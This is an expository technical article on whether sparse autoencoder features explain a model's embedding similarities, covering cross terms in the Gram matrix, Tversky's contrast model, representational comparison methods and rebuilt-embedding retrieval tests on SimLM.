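# Testing sparse dictionary features against a model's own similarity behaviour

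## Sparse features, similarity behaviour and what a test must show

Language and image models represent each input as a long list of numbers called an embedding. Search engines and recommendation systems compare inputs by comparing their embeddings. Researchers do the same with the vectors that a language model computes internally while it processes text, which are also embeddings. The numbers aren't labelled, so a high similarity between two documents doesn't show why the model treats them as alike. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites an embedding as a sum of a few components, or features, chosen from thousands or even millions. Many features are easy to name ("Golden Gate Bridge", "errors in code"). The features that two inputs share might explain why the model treats them as alike, but this needs testing, because a feature can have a clear name and still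 contribute little to what the model does.

Sparse representations of meaning are older than SAEs on language models. In the 2010s, researchers converted word vectors into sparse ones and tested them against human ratings of word pairs. In *Using sparse semantic embeddings learned from multimodal text and image data*, Derby, Miller and colleagues (2018) found that sparse vectors of 200 dimensions did about as well as the 1,000-dimensional vectors they were made from. In *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024) presented one of the first applications of SAEs to text embeddings, using the abstracts of more than 420,000 scientific papers.

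### Embeddings and similarity scores

An embedding with $d$ numbers is a point, or an arrow from the origin, in a space of $d$ dimensions. Two formulas do most of the work of comparing embeddings. The dot product multiplies matching coordinates and adds up the results. Cosine similarity divides the dot product by the lengths of both arrows, which leaves only the angle between them:

$$x \cdot y = \sum_{i=1}^{d} x_i y_i, \qquad \cos(x,y) = \frac{x \cdot y}{\lVert x \rVert \, \lVert y \rVert}$$

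For example, the two-dimensional embeddings A = (3, 4), B = (4, 3) and C = (10, 0) have lengths 5, 5 and 10.

| Pair | Dot product | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 24 | 0.96 |
| A and C | 30 | 0.60 |
| B and C | 40 | 0.80 |

A vector A can be closest to B by cosine but closest to C by dot product, because C is long. What the model treats as similar therefore depends on the scoring rule. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) studies simple linear recommendation models trained with the dot product. For one common training objective, the embedding dimensions could be rescaled in ways that changed the cosines but left every prediction the same. In an extreme case, each item ended up similar only to itself. A fair test of features therefore uses the same score that the system uses in operation.

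### Why single dimensions are hard to read

Nothing in the similarity scores favours embeddings whose individual coordinates have meanings, such as coordinate 17 meaning "is about tennis". Rotating all the embeddings together changes every coordinate but leaves every dot product and cosine the same. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) makes the related point that applying an invertible linear map to word embeddings, then undoing it in the weights that follow, gives entirely different axes without changing what the model computes.

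A network may also have more components to store than it has dimensions. A space of $d$ dimensions has only $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $d$. A network can use these to store the extra components, an arrangement known as superposition. Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks to represent five components of differing importance in two dimensions. When the components were usually all present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, arranged as a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions in the pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so one component at full strength also registers as about 0.31 of each neighbour. This interference is tolerable when components are sparse, because they are rarely present at the same time.

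Elhage and colleagues cautioned that the toy result may not fully carry over to large models, and how far it does is still uncertain, but measurements on a production model are consistent with it. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on the internal vectors of Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet and looked for single neurons that behaved like the resulting features. For 82% of the features they checked, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature. The features also did not line up with the coordinates of the vectors used to train the SAEs.

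The hypothesis behind SAEs is that each embedding is a sparse sum of fixed directions, one for each of a very large number of underlying factors. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) adopts this as a formal postulate and tests its consequences with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on two large text-embedding models. If the postulate holds and the directions are spread out well enough, compressed sensing guarantees that a sparse set of factors can be recovered from the embedding, even though it has fewer dimensions than there are factors. An SAE attempts this recovery in practice, so its features are estimates of the factors and may be wrong.

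### How a sparse autoencoder works

The encoder comes first. It takes an embedding $x$ and computes one number for each feature:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\, x + b_{\mathrm{enc}})$$

Each row of the matrix $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ works as a template that the encoder compares with $x$ by dot product. The vector $b_{\mathrm{enc}}$ shifts the results, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The entry $z_i$ is the activation of feature $i$, and the features with non-zero activations form the input's active set. The decoder then rebuilds the embedding from the activations:

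$$\hat{x} = b_{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_i z_i w_i$$

Here $w_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and all the directions together make up the dictionary. The result $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder over many embeddings to make a loss small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

The squared term measures the reconstruction error. The other term, the L1 penalty, charges for activation, at a price $\lambda$ that the researcher chooses. (This form assumes directions of length one. Otherwise the network could dodge the charge with tiny activations and very long directions.)

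Suppose the dictionary for the toy embeddings has three directions, $w_1 = (1, 0)$, $w_2 = (0, 1)$ and $w_3 = (0.6, 0.8)$, and no bias. A equals both $3w_1 + 4w_2$, with a total activation of 7, and $5w_3$, with a total of 5, so the penalty is lower for the sum with a single active feature. The exact sums with the lowest total activation are $1.75w_1 + 3.75w_3$ for B and $10w_1$ for C, though a real encoder only approximates such sums. With these sums, B shares a feature with each of the others, but A and C share none. The cosine between A and C is still 0.60 because $w_1$ and $w_3$ point partly the same way. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (Liu, Issa and colleagues, 2026) shows that similarity depends on both the activations and the Gram matrix, the table of dot products between directions.

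The L1 penalty has a known defect. It charges for the size of an activation when the aim is to limit how many there are, so it drags every activation towards zero. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, replaced it with a rule called TopK:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{pre}})\big)$$

The encoder keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero. The decoder adds back the learned offset $b_{\mathrm{pre}}$. Training minimises reconstruction error without an L1 penalty. Gao and colleagues used this top-$k$ rule to train an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4. O'Neill and colleagues used it for their paper abstracts, with $k$ between 16 and 128. Both groups added a loss term to revive dead features, which stop activating during training.

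TopK forces the same number of features on every input, however simple or complicated. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) introduced BatchTopK, which keeps the $n \times k$ largest activations across a batch of $n$ inputs, so one input may have a single active feature and another more than 80. After training, the method switches to a fixed threshold so that an input's features don't depend on the other inputs in the batch. The threshold is the smallest positive activation in a batch, averaged over a number of batches, and activations below it are set to zero. The choice of rule affects any comparison by shared features, because some inputs have more features to share under BatchTopK, while under TopK all inputs have essentially the same number.

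Whatever the rule, an SAE's reconstruction loses part of the embedding. The SAEs of Templeton and colleagues used fewer than 300 active features per token on average and accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the model's internal vectors. The rest of the variance could matter a good deal for similarity, and the loss function has no term for preserving similarity.

### How features get their names

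Training produces numbered directions without descriptions. To name one, a researcher collects the inputs on which its activation is highest and looks for what they have in common. Large dictionaries have too many features to label by hand, so a language model usually does it. O'Neill and colleagues gave GPT-4o the five abstracts with the highest activations, along with random abstracts on which the feature was inactive, and asked for a label. They then gave a smaller model the label and further abstracts, and it gave a confidence rating that the feature would be active on each. The interpretability score measures how well these ratings match whether the feature was active. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) extended this kind of pipeline to millions of features.

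A name obtained this way summarises when the feature is active, sometimes loosely. Gao and colleagues cite a feature that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An earlier method gave a high score to the explanation "stop", even though it is far too broad.

Even an accurate name for a feature leaves open what the feature does. Templeton and colleagues describe a feature that was active on a misspelt variable in Python, C and Scheme but not on typos in English prose. They concluded that it represented errors in code, but added that the evidence so far showed only a response to bugs. To test for an effect, they forced the activation up on correct code, and the model produced an error message for a program that had no error. Here the name and the effect agreed. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues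 (2025) describe a feature for which they differ. It is active mainly on text about business and finance, but amplifying it promotes the concept of war (as in "trade war" or "bidding war"). Someone who had read only the activating texts would have labelled it "business competition" and missed this effect. *From Input to Output* (2026) accordingly describes what activates a feature and what the feature promotes separately, along with the link between them. In its example, a feature is active on "cat" and "kitten" and promotes "cute" and "lovely".

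A good name does not even show that the model learned anything. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, replaced the weights of language models with random numbers and trained SAEs on the randomized models. In many settings, the interpretability scores were close to those for the trained models. The features from the randomized models tended to be simpler, often tied to one or a few tokens, but the average score did not reflect this difference.

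### What counts as the model's similarity behaviour

If names are not enough, features need to be compared with something the model produces, such as its similarity behaviour. This takes several forms. The most detailed is the score for each pair of inputs. Nearest neighbours are the inputs that score highest against a given one. A ranking orders a whole collection against a query, as in dense retrieval, where a search system sorts documents by how close their embeddings are to the query's. *Decoding Dense Embeddings* (2025) applies SAEs to a dense retrieval model and observes that earlier work had mostly interpreted the embeddings and left the search results unexplained.

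The remaining form is the odd-one-out choice, which comes from psychology. The odd one out of three items is the one left over when the two most similar are paired. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2024) uses this procedure to treat an image network like a participant in an experiment. In the toy case, the odd one out is C under the cosine and A under the dot product.

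These forms keep different amounts of the information in the scores. A ranking depends only on the order of the scores, and an odd-one-out choice depends only on which of three numbers is the largest. A dictionary can therefore predict the choices even when it gets the scores badly wrong, and a small error in the scores can swap two documents that were almost tied for first place.

Agreement with people is a separate question. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) scores image networks by their odd-one-out accuracy, which *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (2023) defines as the proportion of triplets where the network's choice matches the human one. The 2022 study found that scaling up networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, made them better at classifying but did not consistently bring them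 closer to human similarity judgements. Part of the gap may be structural. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) cites the psychologist Amos Tversky's 1977 evidence that human similarity judgements are asymmetric and depend on context. A cosine is the same in both directions and does not depend on the other items being compared, although later work by Robert Nosofsky showed that geometric similarity can fit human judgements well if the dimensions are reweighted for each context.

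In a test of features, the features must explain the model's own choice, even where people would disagree with it. Suppose a network pairs a photograph of a dog with one of a tractor because both have grass in the background. A dictionary's explanation of that choice has to include the grass. If it returns only "dog" and "tractor", it has failed, however sensible the labels look.

### Three separate questions

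The claim that features explain a model's similarities has three parts. The first is that a person or a language model can describe a feature well enough to predict when it is active. The second is that the features together reproduce the model's scores, neighbours, rankings or odd-one-out choices. The third is that changing one feature's activation (an intervention) alters the similarities or the output in the way the feature's description suggests.

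A dictionary can preserve a model's similarities without explaining them. Gao and colleagues describe a limiting case, an infinitely large dictionary with one active feature per input. It could contain a direction for every possible embedding and reconstruct each one perfectly, which would preserve all the similarities, but the features would explain nothing. Conversely, a set of well-described features may omit whatever determines a close ranking.

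Intervening on an embedding by moving it along a feature's direction will almost always change some of its similarity scores, simply because of the arithmetic, so a change alone is weak evidence. A change specific to the feature's topic is more informative. For example, raising a "neuroscience" feature in a query should move neuroscience papers up the ranking and leave the other papers roughly where they were.

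Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) provide the closest precedent for testing these questions separately, in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*. They tested dictionaries for the small language model GPT-2 Small on a task where the model must work out which of two people receives an object. Separate tests measured how well the reconstructions supported the task, how well edits to a few features controlled the answer, and how well the features matched known attributes of the sentence. The control test did not use the features' names, so a dictionary that nobody could interpret might still have passed. The SAEs did find interpretable features, but these controlled the model less well than features built from labelled attributes. That result concerns the model's output and may not hold for similarities.

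The better-known negative results do not decide the matter either. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, review two large evaluations in which SAEs did worse than simple baselines at detecting a concept chosen in advance. One of the two also found that prompting and fine-tuning steered a model better than SAEs did. They argue that SAEs are better suited to discovering concepts that nobody specified beforehand. Explaining why a model treats two documents as similar looks more like discovery, because the relevant concept is unknown. Such an explanation is also harder to check, because the features can be compared only with the model's behaviour and not with a list of right answers.

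## How feature activations add up to a similarity score

The dot product of two embeddings expands into a sum over features, so anyone who has the dictionary can work out how much of a similarity score comes from the features that two inputs share. Let the matrix $D$ hold the feature directions $w_i$ as its columns, let $b$ be the decoder's offset, and let $e = x - \hat{x}$ be the reconstruction error. Then an embedding is $x = Dz + b + e$. For a second input with embedding $x'$, activations $z'$ and error $e'$, multiplying out gives

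$$x \cdot x' = z^\top G z' \;+\; \big[\, b \cdot (Dz + Dz') + b \cdot b \,\big] \;+\; \big[\, e \cdot x' + e' \cdot x - e \cdot e' \,\big], \qquad G = D^\top D$$

Here $G$ is the Gram matrix, whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is $w_i \cdot w_j$. The first bracket holds the terms due to the offset and the second holds those due to the error. The feature part splits again:

$$z^\top G z' = \sum_i z_i z'_i \lVert w_i \rVert^2 \;+\; \sum_{i \neq j} z_i z'_j \,(w_i \cdot w_j)$$

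The first sum uses the diagonal entries of $G$ and adds the contributions of features active in both inputs. The second sum contains the cross terms, which use the off-diagonal entries to pair each active feature of one input with every different active feature of the other. A pair contributes unless the two features' directions are perpendicular.

The identity holds for any dictionary, even one made of random directions, because $e$ contains whatever the features miss. A perfect match between the full formula and the model's score is therefore not evidence that the features are good. The useful measure is how much of the score the shared features account for without the other terms.

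### Three inputs with no feature in common

The toy dictionary with directions $w_1 = (1, 0)$, $w_2 = (0, 1)$ and $w_3 = (0.6, 0.8)$ has the Gram matrix

$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0.6 \\ 0 & 1 & 0.8 \\ 0.6 & 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose that input P activates only feature 1, Q only feature 3 and R only feature 2, with no offset or error. The cosine is 0.6 for P and Q, 0.8 for Q and R, and 0 for P and R, so the model pairs Q with R and leaves out P. Counting shared features would not predict this choice, because no two of these inputs share a feature and all three pairs would tie at zero.

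Cross terms can also reverse the similarity ranking that shared features alone would give. The earlier toy embeddings were A = $5w_3$, B = $1.75w_1 + 3.75w_3$ and C = $10w_1$. Their dot products split into shared-feature terms and cross terms as follows.

| Pair | Shared features | Cross terms | Dot product | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 18.75 | 5.25 | 24 | 0.96 |
| A and C | 0 | 30 | 30 | 0.60 |
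| B and C | 17.5 | 22.5 | 40 | 0.80 |

The shared features put A and B first, but the dot product puts them last.

Directions in a real dictionary are usually much closer to perpendicular, but there are many more pairs of them. Two inputs with 32 active features each have at most 32 shared features and around a thousand cross terms. If the activations are all equal and the embeddings have a length of about one, each shared feature adds about 0.03 to the score. If the cosines between directions are typically 0.03 in size and their signs are random, the cross terms mostly cancel and total about 0.03, roughly what one shared feature adds. If the cosines instead all have the same sign, the total is about 0.96. The effect of the cross terms depends more on whether the cosines tend to share a sign than on how small they are.

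### Lengths, offsets and errors

Cosine similarity uses the Gram matrix a second time, in the lengths of the embeddings, because the squared length of an embedding is $z^\top G z$ when there is no offset or error. Without its cross terms, B would have length 4.14 instead of 5.

Dividing by length also makes the score depend on features that only one input has. Suppose a document gains a feature whose direction is perpendicular to everything else in the document and the query. The document's dot product with the query stays the same, but its embedding becomes longer, so the cosine falls. Cosine therefore penalises a document for content that the query lacks. In the table, dividing by length makes the shared features and the full score agree on the order, which they did not do for the dot product.

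The offset adds the same $b \cdot b$ to every pair's score. The term $b \cdot Dz'$ depends only on the second input, so in a search it favours some documents whatever the query. These terms can be large. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), the internal vectors of transformers cluster around a dominant mean direction. Subtracting the mean from every embedding removes much of this common part, but the resulting score differs from the one the system uses.

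Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) show in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* that if embeddings have length one and errors are no longer than $\epsilon$, the error terms change the score by at most $3\epsilon$. This limit guarantees little for realistic SAEs. An SAE that accounts for 90% of the variance of centred embeddings leaves errors about 0.32 times as long as the embeddings, which makes the limit 0.95. The actual change may be much smaller, but it has to be measured.

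### Tversky's common and distinctive features

Psychologists were explaining similarity by features long before anyone trained an SAE. Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, represented each object as a set of features. If objects $a$ and $b$ have feature sets $A$ and $B$, their similarity depends only on the features they have in common ($A \cap B$), those that only $a$ has ($A - B$) and those that only $b$ has ($B - A$). With some further axioms, this leads to the contrast model:

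$$S(a,b) = \theta f(A \cap B) - \alpha f(A - B) - \beta f(B - A)$$

The function $f$ measures how salient a set of features is, and the weights $\theta$, $\alpha$ and $\beta are non-negative. In Tversky's example, the objects are block letters and the features are their strokes. E is more similar to F than to I because it shares more strokes with F. A variant, the ratio model, divides the common features by a weighted total. With $\alpha$ and $\beta$ both set to one, it gives the fraction of all features in either object that both objects share, a standard measure of overlap between sets.

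Tversky proposed the model as an alternative to geometric models of similarity. Distances are symmetric, but people judged North Korea to be more similar to China than China to North Korea. The contrast model allows this when $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$, because the distinctive features of the first object then count for more, and North Korea was the less salient country. Distances must also obey the triangle inequality, which some judgements seem to violate. Jamaica resembles Cuba in geography and Cuba resembled Russia in politics, but Jamaica and Russia are not alike at all.

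A cosine is symmetric, but it has cross terms, which compare a feature of $a$ with a different feature of $b$. The contrast model has no such terms, and the distinctive features of $a$ and $b$ enter it separately. If the three features in the P, Q and R example are equally salient, the contrast model gives all three pairs the same score.

Unequal salience doesn't solve this in general. For example, four inputs might have one feature each, "violin", "cello", "spaniel" and "terrier", and a model might treat the two instruments as similar and the two dogs as similar. For violin to be closer to cello than to spaniel, "cello" must be less salient than "spaniel". For terrier to be closer to spaniel than to cello, "spaniel" must be less salient than "cello". These requirements contradict each other if distinctive features have any weight.

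The natural fix is to add the features "string instrument" and "dog", so that each relation becomes a shared feature. The same can be done with the vectors. Since $w_3 = 0.6w_1 + 0.8w_2$, a dictionary containing only $w_1$ and $w_2$ would describe Q with two features, one shared with P and the other with R. The cross terms would disappear and the scores would stay the same, but the description would be less sparse. How much of a similarity comes from shared features therefore depends partly on the dictionary, and different dictionaries can fit the same embeddings.

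*On the similarity of features*, a critique of Tversky, argues that people identify features by judging similarity, so features can't be defined in advance or apart from context. This objection applies only partly to an SAE, because its training picks the features without human similarity judgments. But some similarity between features remains, and the Gram matrix records it. Tversky's formula is still used in machine learning, and *Tversky Neural Networks* (2025) makes it differentiable so that networks can be trained with it.

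### When two models share features but not similarities

Researchers also use the Gram matrix to compare two networks. In representational similarity analysis (RSA), they give both networks the same inputs, compute a table for each network of the similarities between all pairs of inputs, and correlate the two tables. Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the tables in a slightly different way.

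Liu and colleagues worked out what both methods measure when each network stores $n$ features in $m$ dimensions, with $m$ smaller than $n$. They assume that the code is linear, so each embedding is exactly a weighted sum of feature directions, with no offset or error. They also assume white covariance, meaning that the activations have mean zero and equal variance and are uncorrelated with one another. Each entry in a network's table is then $z^\top G z'$. Averaged over many inputs, the activations drop out, and both methods approach the same value:

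$$\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(G_a G_b)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Tr}(G_a^2)\,\mathrm{Tr}(G_b^2)}}$$

This is the cosine between the two Gram matrices, each flattened into a vector. If the two networks' feature directions are random and independent, the expected value is about $m/n$ when $m$ is much smaller than $n$. Two such networks that store the same 1,000 features in 100 dimensions would score only about 0.1.

The effect can even reverse a comparison. Liu and colleagues simulated pairs of systems with 1,000 features each, where the two systems shared 70% to 100% of their features. Some pairs that shared only part of their features scored higher on linear CKA than pairs that shared all of them, because the pairs with identical features included a more heavily compressed system. So a complete list of a model's active features doesn't determine which inputs the model treats as similar, since two models could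 represent the same features for every input and still rank the inputs' similarity differently.

These assumptions are strong, because real features occur together and SAE activations are never negative, so their mean isn't zero. The independence assumption is also doubtful. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) trained small networks from ten random starting points and compared the cosines between class directions across networks. With 90 classes in 30 dimensions, the correlation between networks was 0.17 when the inputs were uncorrelated and 0.80 when they were globally correlated. Networks trained on similarly structured data may therefore have similar Gram matrices, in which case $m/n$ would underestimate their agreement. Liu and colleagues note that their analysis doesn't cover such networks.

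If two models encode shared content in different directions, comparing their features instead of their embeddings should reveal it. Liu and colleagues tested this in simulations where they knew the underlying factors. SAEs trained without access to those factors recovered much of the lost agreement if the factors were sparse enough to recover. The researchers then compared 630 pairs of layers from two families of pretrained image models, DINO and CLIP, on 50,000 photographs. For most pairs, a linear regression predicted one model's raw embeddings better from the other's SAE features than from the other's raw embeddings.

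However, that comparison favours the features. The SAEs for each pair were trained jointly, partly to rebuild one model's embeddings from the other's activations. They also had twice as many features as the embeddings had dimensions. Some of the gain may come from the joint training rather than from undoing superposition.

In *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025) trained a separate SAE for each network, which avoids the first problem. Their main measure, soft-matching, pairs up the units of two networks and averages the correlations between paired units. Superposition lowers this score as well. If a neuron in one network carries a single feature and its best match in the other carries an equal mix of three, their correlation is at most $1/\sqrt{3}$, or about 0.58.

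In small networks trained on 64 known factors, replacing neurons with SAE features raised the matching score for networks with 16 or 32 neurons. It lowered the score for networks with 8 neurons, possibly because these networks had few factors in common. Longon and colleagues also trained pairs of image networks from different random starts. Using SAE features raised the score at both layers they tested in a vision transformer and at a deep layer of ResNet50, but lowered it at an intermediate ResNet50 layer.

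Linear regression gave a more mixed result. SAE features from one network generally predicted the other network's neurons better than the first network's neurons did. Predicting SAE features from SAE features mostly worked less well than predicting neurons from neurons, which the researchers attribute to redundant features and to reconstruction errors in both the predictors and the targets. SAE features also improved predictions of human brain responses to photographs, by 13.9% for ResNet50 and 3.5% for the vision transformer in the one subject reported in detail. Longon and colleagues acknowledge that the SAEs may have built new representations instead of separating existing ones. Soft-matching is also only indirect evidence about similarity behaviour, because rotating a network's embeddings changes the soft-matching score but none of the similarities.

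Bangachev and colleagues tested similarities more directly, by comparing nearest neighbours. They took 30 sets of embeddings of captioned photographs from language, text-embedding, image and multimodal models, and trained a TopK SAE on each. In samples of 1,000 items, they measured how many of each item's ten nearest neighbours two models shared. Overlap was usually higher when they found the neighbours from the sparse activations than from the original embeddings, especially between a text model and an image model. It was sometimes lower between the image embeddings of two multimodal models, and text models that already agreed closely gained little. When they used 100 neighbours instead of ten, overlap consistently fell. They argue that models share local rather than global structure, and that 100 neighbours out of 1,000 items already reflect the global arrangement.

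Finding neighbours from the activations alone amounts to setting every cross term to zero. If these sparse neighbours had matched each model's own neighbours, the overlap between models couldn't have changed. Where the overlap rose, the features must have departed from the similarity behaviour of at least one of the two models, which is a problem for anyone who wants to explain a particular model.

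Bangachev and colleagues also prove that shared features can be enough to identify close neighbours. If the cross terms and errors are small enough, two inputs with a sufficiently high dot product must share many features, and two inputs that share enough features must have a high dot product. This condition is demanding, since even with no error, 32 equally active features would require every pair of directions to have a cosine below about 0.03. They found that the average size of these cosines falls as embeddings get more dimensions, but a few closely related features could still have much larger cosines with one another.

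Even without cross terms, counting shared features can mislead because activations vary widely in size. In the text-embedding model BGE-base, the 95th percentile of the non-zero activations was 16 times the 5th. A shared feature that is strong in both inputs can therefore contribute about 250 times as much as one that is weak in both.

### Whether the cross terms are noise

The cross terms can be read either as interference caused by superposition, which a good analysis removes, or as part of what the model does, in which case an explanation without them is wrong. Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Spectral Superposition* that both kinds exist. The features for "marine biology" and "abstract algebra" may overlap only because the two topics rarely occur together, while those for the days of the week may overlap because the model represents their order.

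In one illustration, a model stores "rock", "paper", "scissors", "heads" and "tails" in three dimensions. The first three form a triangle in a plane, and the other two point in opposite directions along a separate axis. The Gram matrix shows two groups, with dot products of zero between them. A list of the five features doesn't show this structure. The dot product of "rock" and "paper" is −0.5, so a meaningful cross term can also lower the similarity score of related inputs.

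Common practice follows the first reading. *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) scores a dictionary by the average absolute cosine between its directions, with zero as the ideal. The toy experiments in *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) give this some support. SAEs with the wrong number of active features mixed several underlying factors into one feature, and the cosines between directions were lowest when the number was right. Some cross terms may therefore come from a badly tuned dictionary rather than from the model.

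The best evidence for the second reading is in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026). Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues trained small autoencoders to compress lists of the words that appear in passages of Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words. The network rebuilds each word from its own signal plus cross terms from the other words present, and a ReLU removes small false positives. The network could barely rebuild "Beatles" when it appeared alone, but the surrounding words improved the result in 81% of the passages that contained it. If cross terms were only noise, the word would have been easiest to rebuild alone. "December" also helped to rebuild "Christmas", while the contributions of all twelve months together nearly cancelled.

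Related words clustered when compression was strong or when training penalised large weights. Helpful and harmful interference occurred in the same network, sometimes for the same word. These autoencoders are far simpler than a language model, but real dictionaries show a sign of the same pattern. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* found that features with closer directions tend to have more similar descriptions. The rank correlation was 0.42, which is well above chance but leaves a lot of the overlap between directions unexplained by the descriptions.

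A search engine that ranks documents by dot product or cosine includes every cross term in the score, whatever its origin. The autoencoders of Prieto and colleagues can suppress harmful interference with a ReLU, but a similarity score has no such filter. If the "marine biology" and "abstract algebra" features happen to point partly the same way, a marine biology query will rank some algebra papers higher. An account of that ranking must include the overlap, even though it reflects no relation between the subjects. Removing the cross terms is reasonable when the aim is instead to find out which features two inputs or two models share.

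The case is less clear for a language model's internal vectors. Later layers process these vectors through their own weights and nonlinearities, which may filter out some of the interference. Researchers use cosine to measure the similarity between two internal vectors, but the model isn't known to use it. A score that leaves out the accidental cross terms might therefore better predict what the model does next.

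## Whether rebuilt embeddings keep the model's rankings

If a dictionary captures what a model uses to compare inputs, embeddings rebuilt from its features should give the same search results as the originals. In the replacement test, a researcher encodes every query and document, rebuilds each embedding from its active features, runs the same search on the rebuilt embeddings and compares the two ranked lists. The rebuilt embeddings' scores still include the cross terms and leave out only the reconstruction error, so any change in the ranking comes from what the features failed to capture.

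Researchers usually also test how readable the features are, and the two kinds of test can favour different dictionaries.

### Three ways to score a ranking

Spearman's rank correlation compares two orderings of the same $n$ documents:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

Here $d_i$ is the number of places by which document $i$ moved. Identical lists score 1 and exactly reversed lists score −1.

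The other common measures use human judgements of which documents are relevant. MRR@10 (mean reciprocal rank) is the average of a score given to each query. A query scores 1 if its first relevant document is ranked first, 1/2 if second, and so on down to 1/10, or zero if the top ten contain no relevant document. Recall@1000 is the share of relevant documents that appear in the top thousand.

MRR and recall measure how good the results are, not how closely they match the model's own. A change in either score means the ranking has changed, but the ranking can also change without affecting either score, because two different lists can be equally good.

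### The test on SimLM

In *Decoding Dense Embeddings*, Park, Kim and Ko ran the replacement test on SimLM, a model that finds passages by comparing embeddings. They trained BatchTopK SAEs on SimLM's embeddings of 8.8 million passages and about half a million training queries from MS MARCO, a collection of web text and search queries. Each SAE had 24,576 features, or 32 for each of SimLM's 768 dimensions. They varied $k$, the average number of active features per embedding, from 32 to 128.

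| Embeddings | Rank correlation | MRR@10 | Recall@1000 | Intruder accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 0.411 | 0.986 | – |
| Rebuilt, $k$ = 32 | 0.928 | 0.328 | 0.964 | 0.859 |
| Rebuilt, $k$ = 48 | 0.936 | 0.338 | 0.968 | 0.829 |
| Rebuilt, $k$ = 64 | 0.949 | 0.347 | 0.973 | 0.808 |
| Rebuilt, $k$ = 128 | 0.959 | 0.371 | 0.980 | 0.764 |

The rank correlations are for the 2019 queries of TREC, a long-running evaluation campaign for search systems. MRR and recall are for MS MARCO's development queries. (The last column belongs to a test of readability, described below.)

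With the rebuilt embeddings, MRR@10 fell by a fifth even though the rank correlation was high, at 0.928. Recall barely changed, so the relevant passage was usually still in the top thousand but ranked lower.

Both can happen because Spearman's formula gives a move of ten places the same weight anywhere in the list, and almost all the places in a long list are too low for any user to see. Suppose a list has 1,000 documents and the only relevant one drops from first place to eleventh, while the ten below it each move up one. The sum of squared moves is 110, so the correlation is still above 0.999999, but that query's MRR@10 falls from 1 to 0.

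By the same formula, 0.928 isn't especially high, because it corresponds to a typical (root-mean-square) move of about 11% of the list's length, or 110 places in a list of 1,000. Even 0.959 corresponds to about 8%. If the top documents had moved that far, search performance would have dropped sharply, so they must have moved much less than most. Their scores probably stand out from the rest, while documents in the middle of the list have scores so close that a small error can reorder them.

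Results for other models and collections confirm that the correlation is a poor measure of how well the top of the list is preserved. Park and colleagues repeated the test on GTR-T5, another retrieval model. With $k$ at 128, its rank correlation on the 2019 queries was also 0.959, but it lost 14% of its NDCG@10, a score that gives more credit for relevant documents nearer the top, while SimLM lost 7%. They also applied the SimLM dictionaries to NFCorpus, a small medical collection not used in training. With $k$ at 32, the rank correlation was only 0.806, but MRR@10 fell by 11%, about half the loss on MS MARCO.

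A more direct measure would be the share of the model's original top ten documents that stay in the top ten after rebuilding. It needs no human judgements and ignores the rest of the list. Park and colleagues don't report it, so their results show that the top of the ranking changed but not how many documents stayed there.

### Clearer features, less faithful rankings

Park and colleagues used an intruder test to see whether the features had recognisable meanings. For each feature, they gave the language model GPT-4.1 mini the nine passages on which the feature was most active and one random passage on which it was inactive. The model had to find the odd passage, and guessing would succeed 10% of the time. It succeeded 86% of the time when $k$ was 32 and 76% when $k$ was 128. For SimLM's raw dimensions, it succeeded 46% of the time.

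Across all four dictionaries, the clearer the features were, the less well the dictionary kept the model's rankings. One possible reason is that with the same number of features and a larger $k$, the average feature is active on more inputs and may take on more than one meaning. A researcher can't assume that the dictionary with the clearest features also explains the search results best. Park and colleagues wrote their feature descriptions for the dictionary with $k$ at 32, so the names they use to explain SimLM's rankings come from the dictionary that reproduced those rankings worst.

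Cai, Bai and colleagues (*Xetrieval*, 2026) compared seven kinds of SAE on the retrieval model e5-large, using reconstruction error, the intruder test and search with rebuilt embeddings. They chose a TopK SAE with 256 active features as the best balance. That is eight times as many active features as in the dictionary Park and colleagues described, which makes for a long explanation of one passage.

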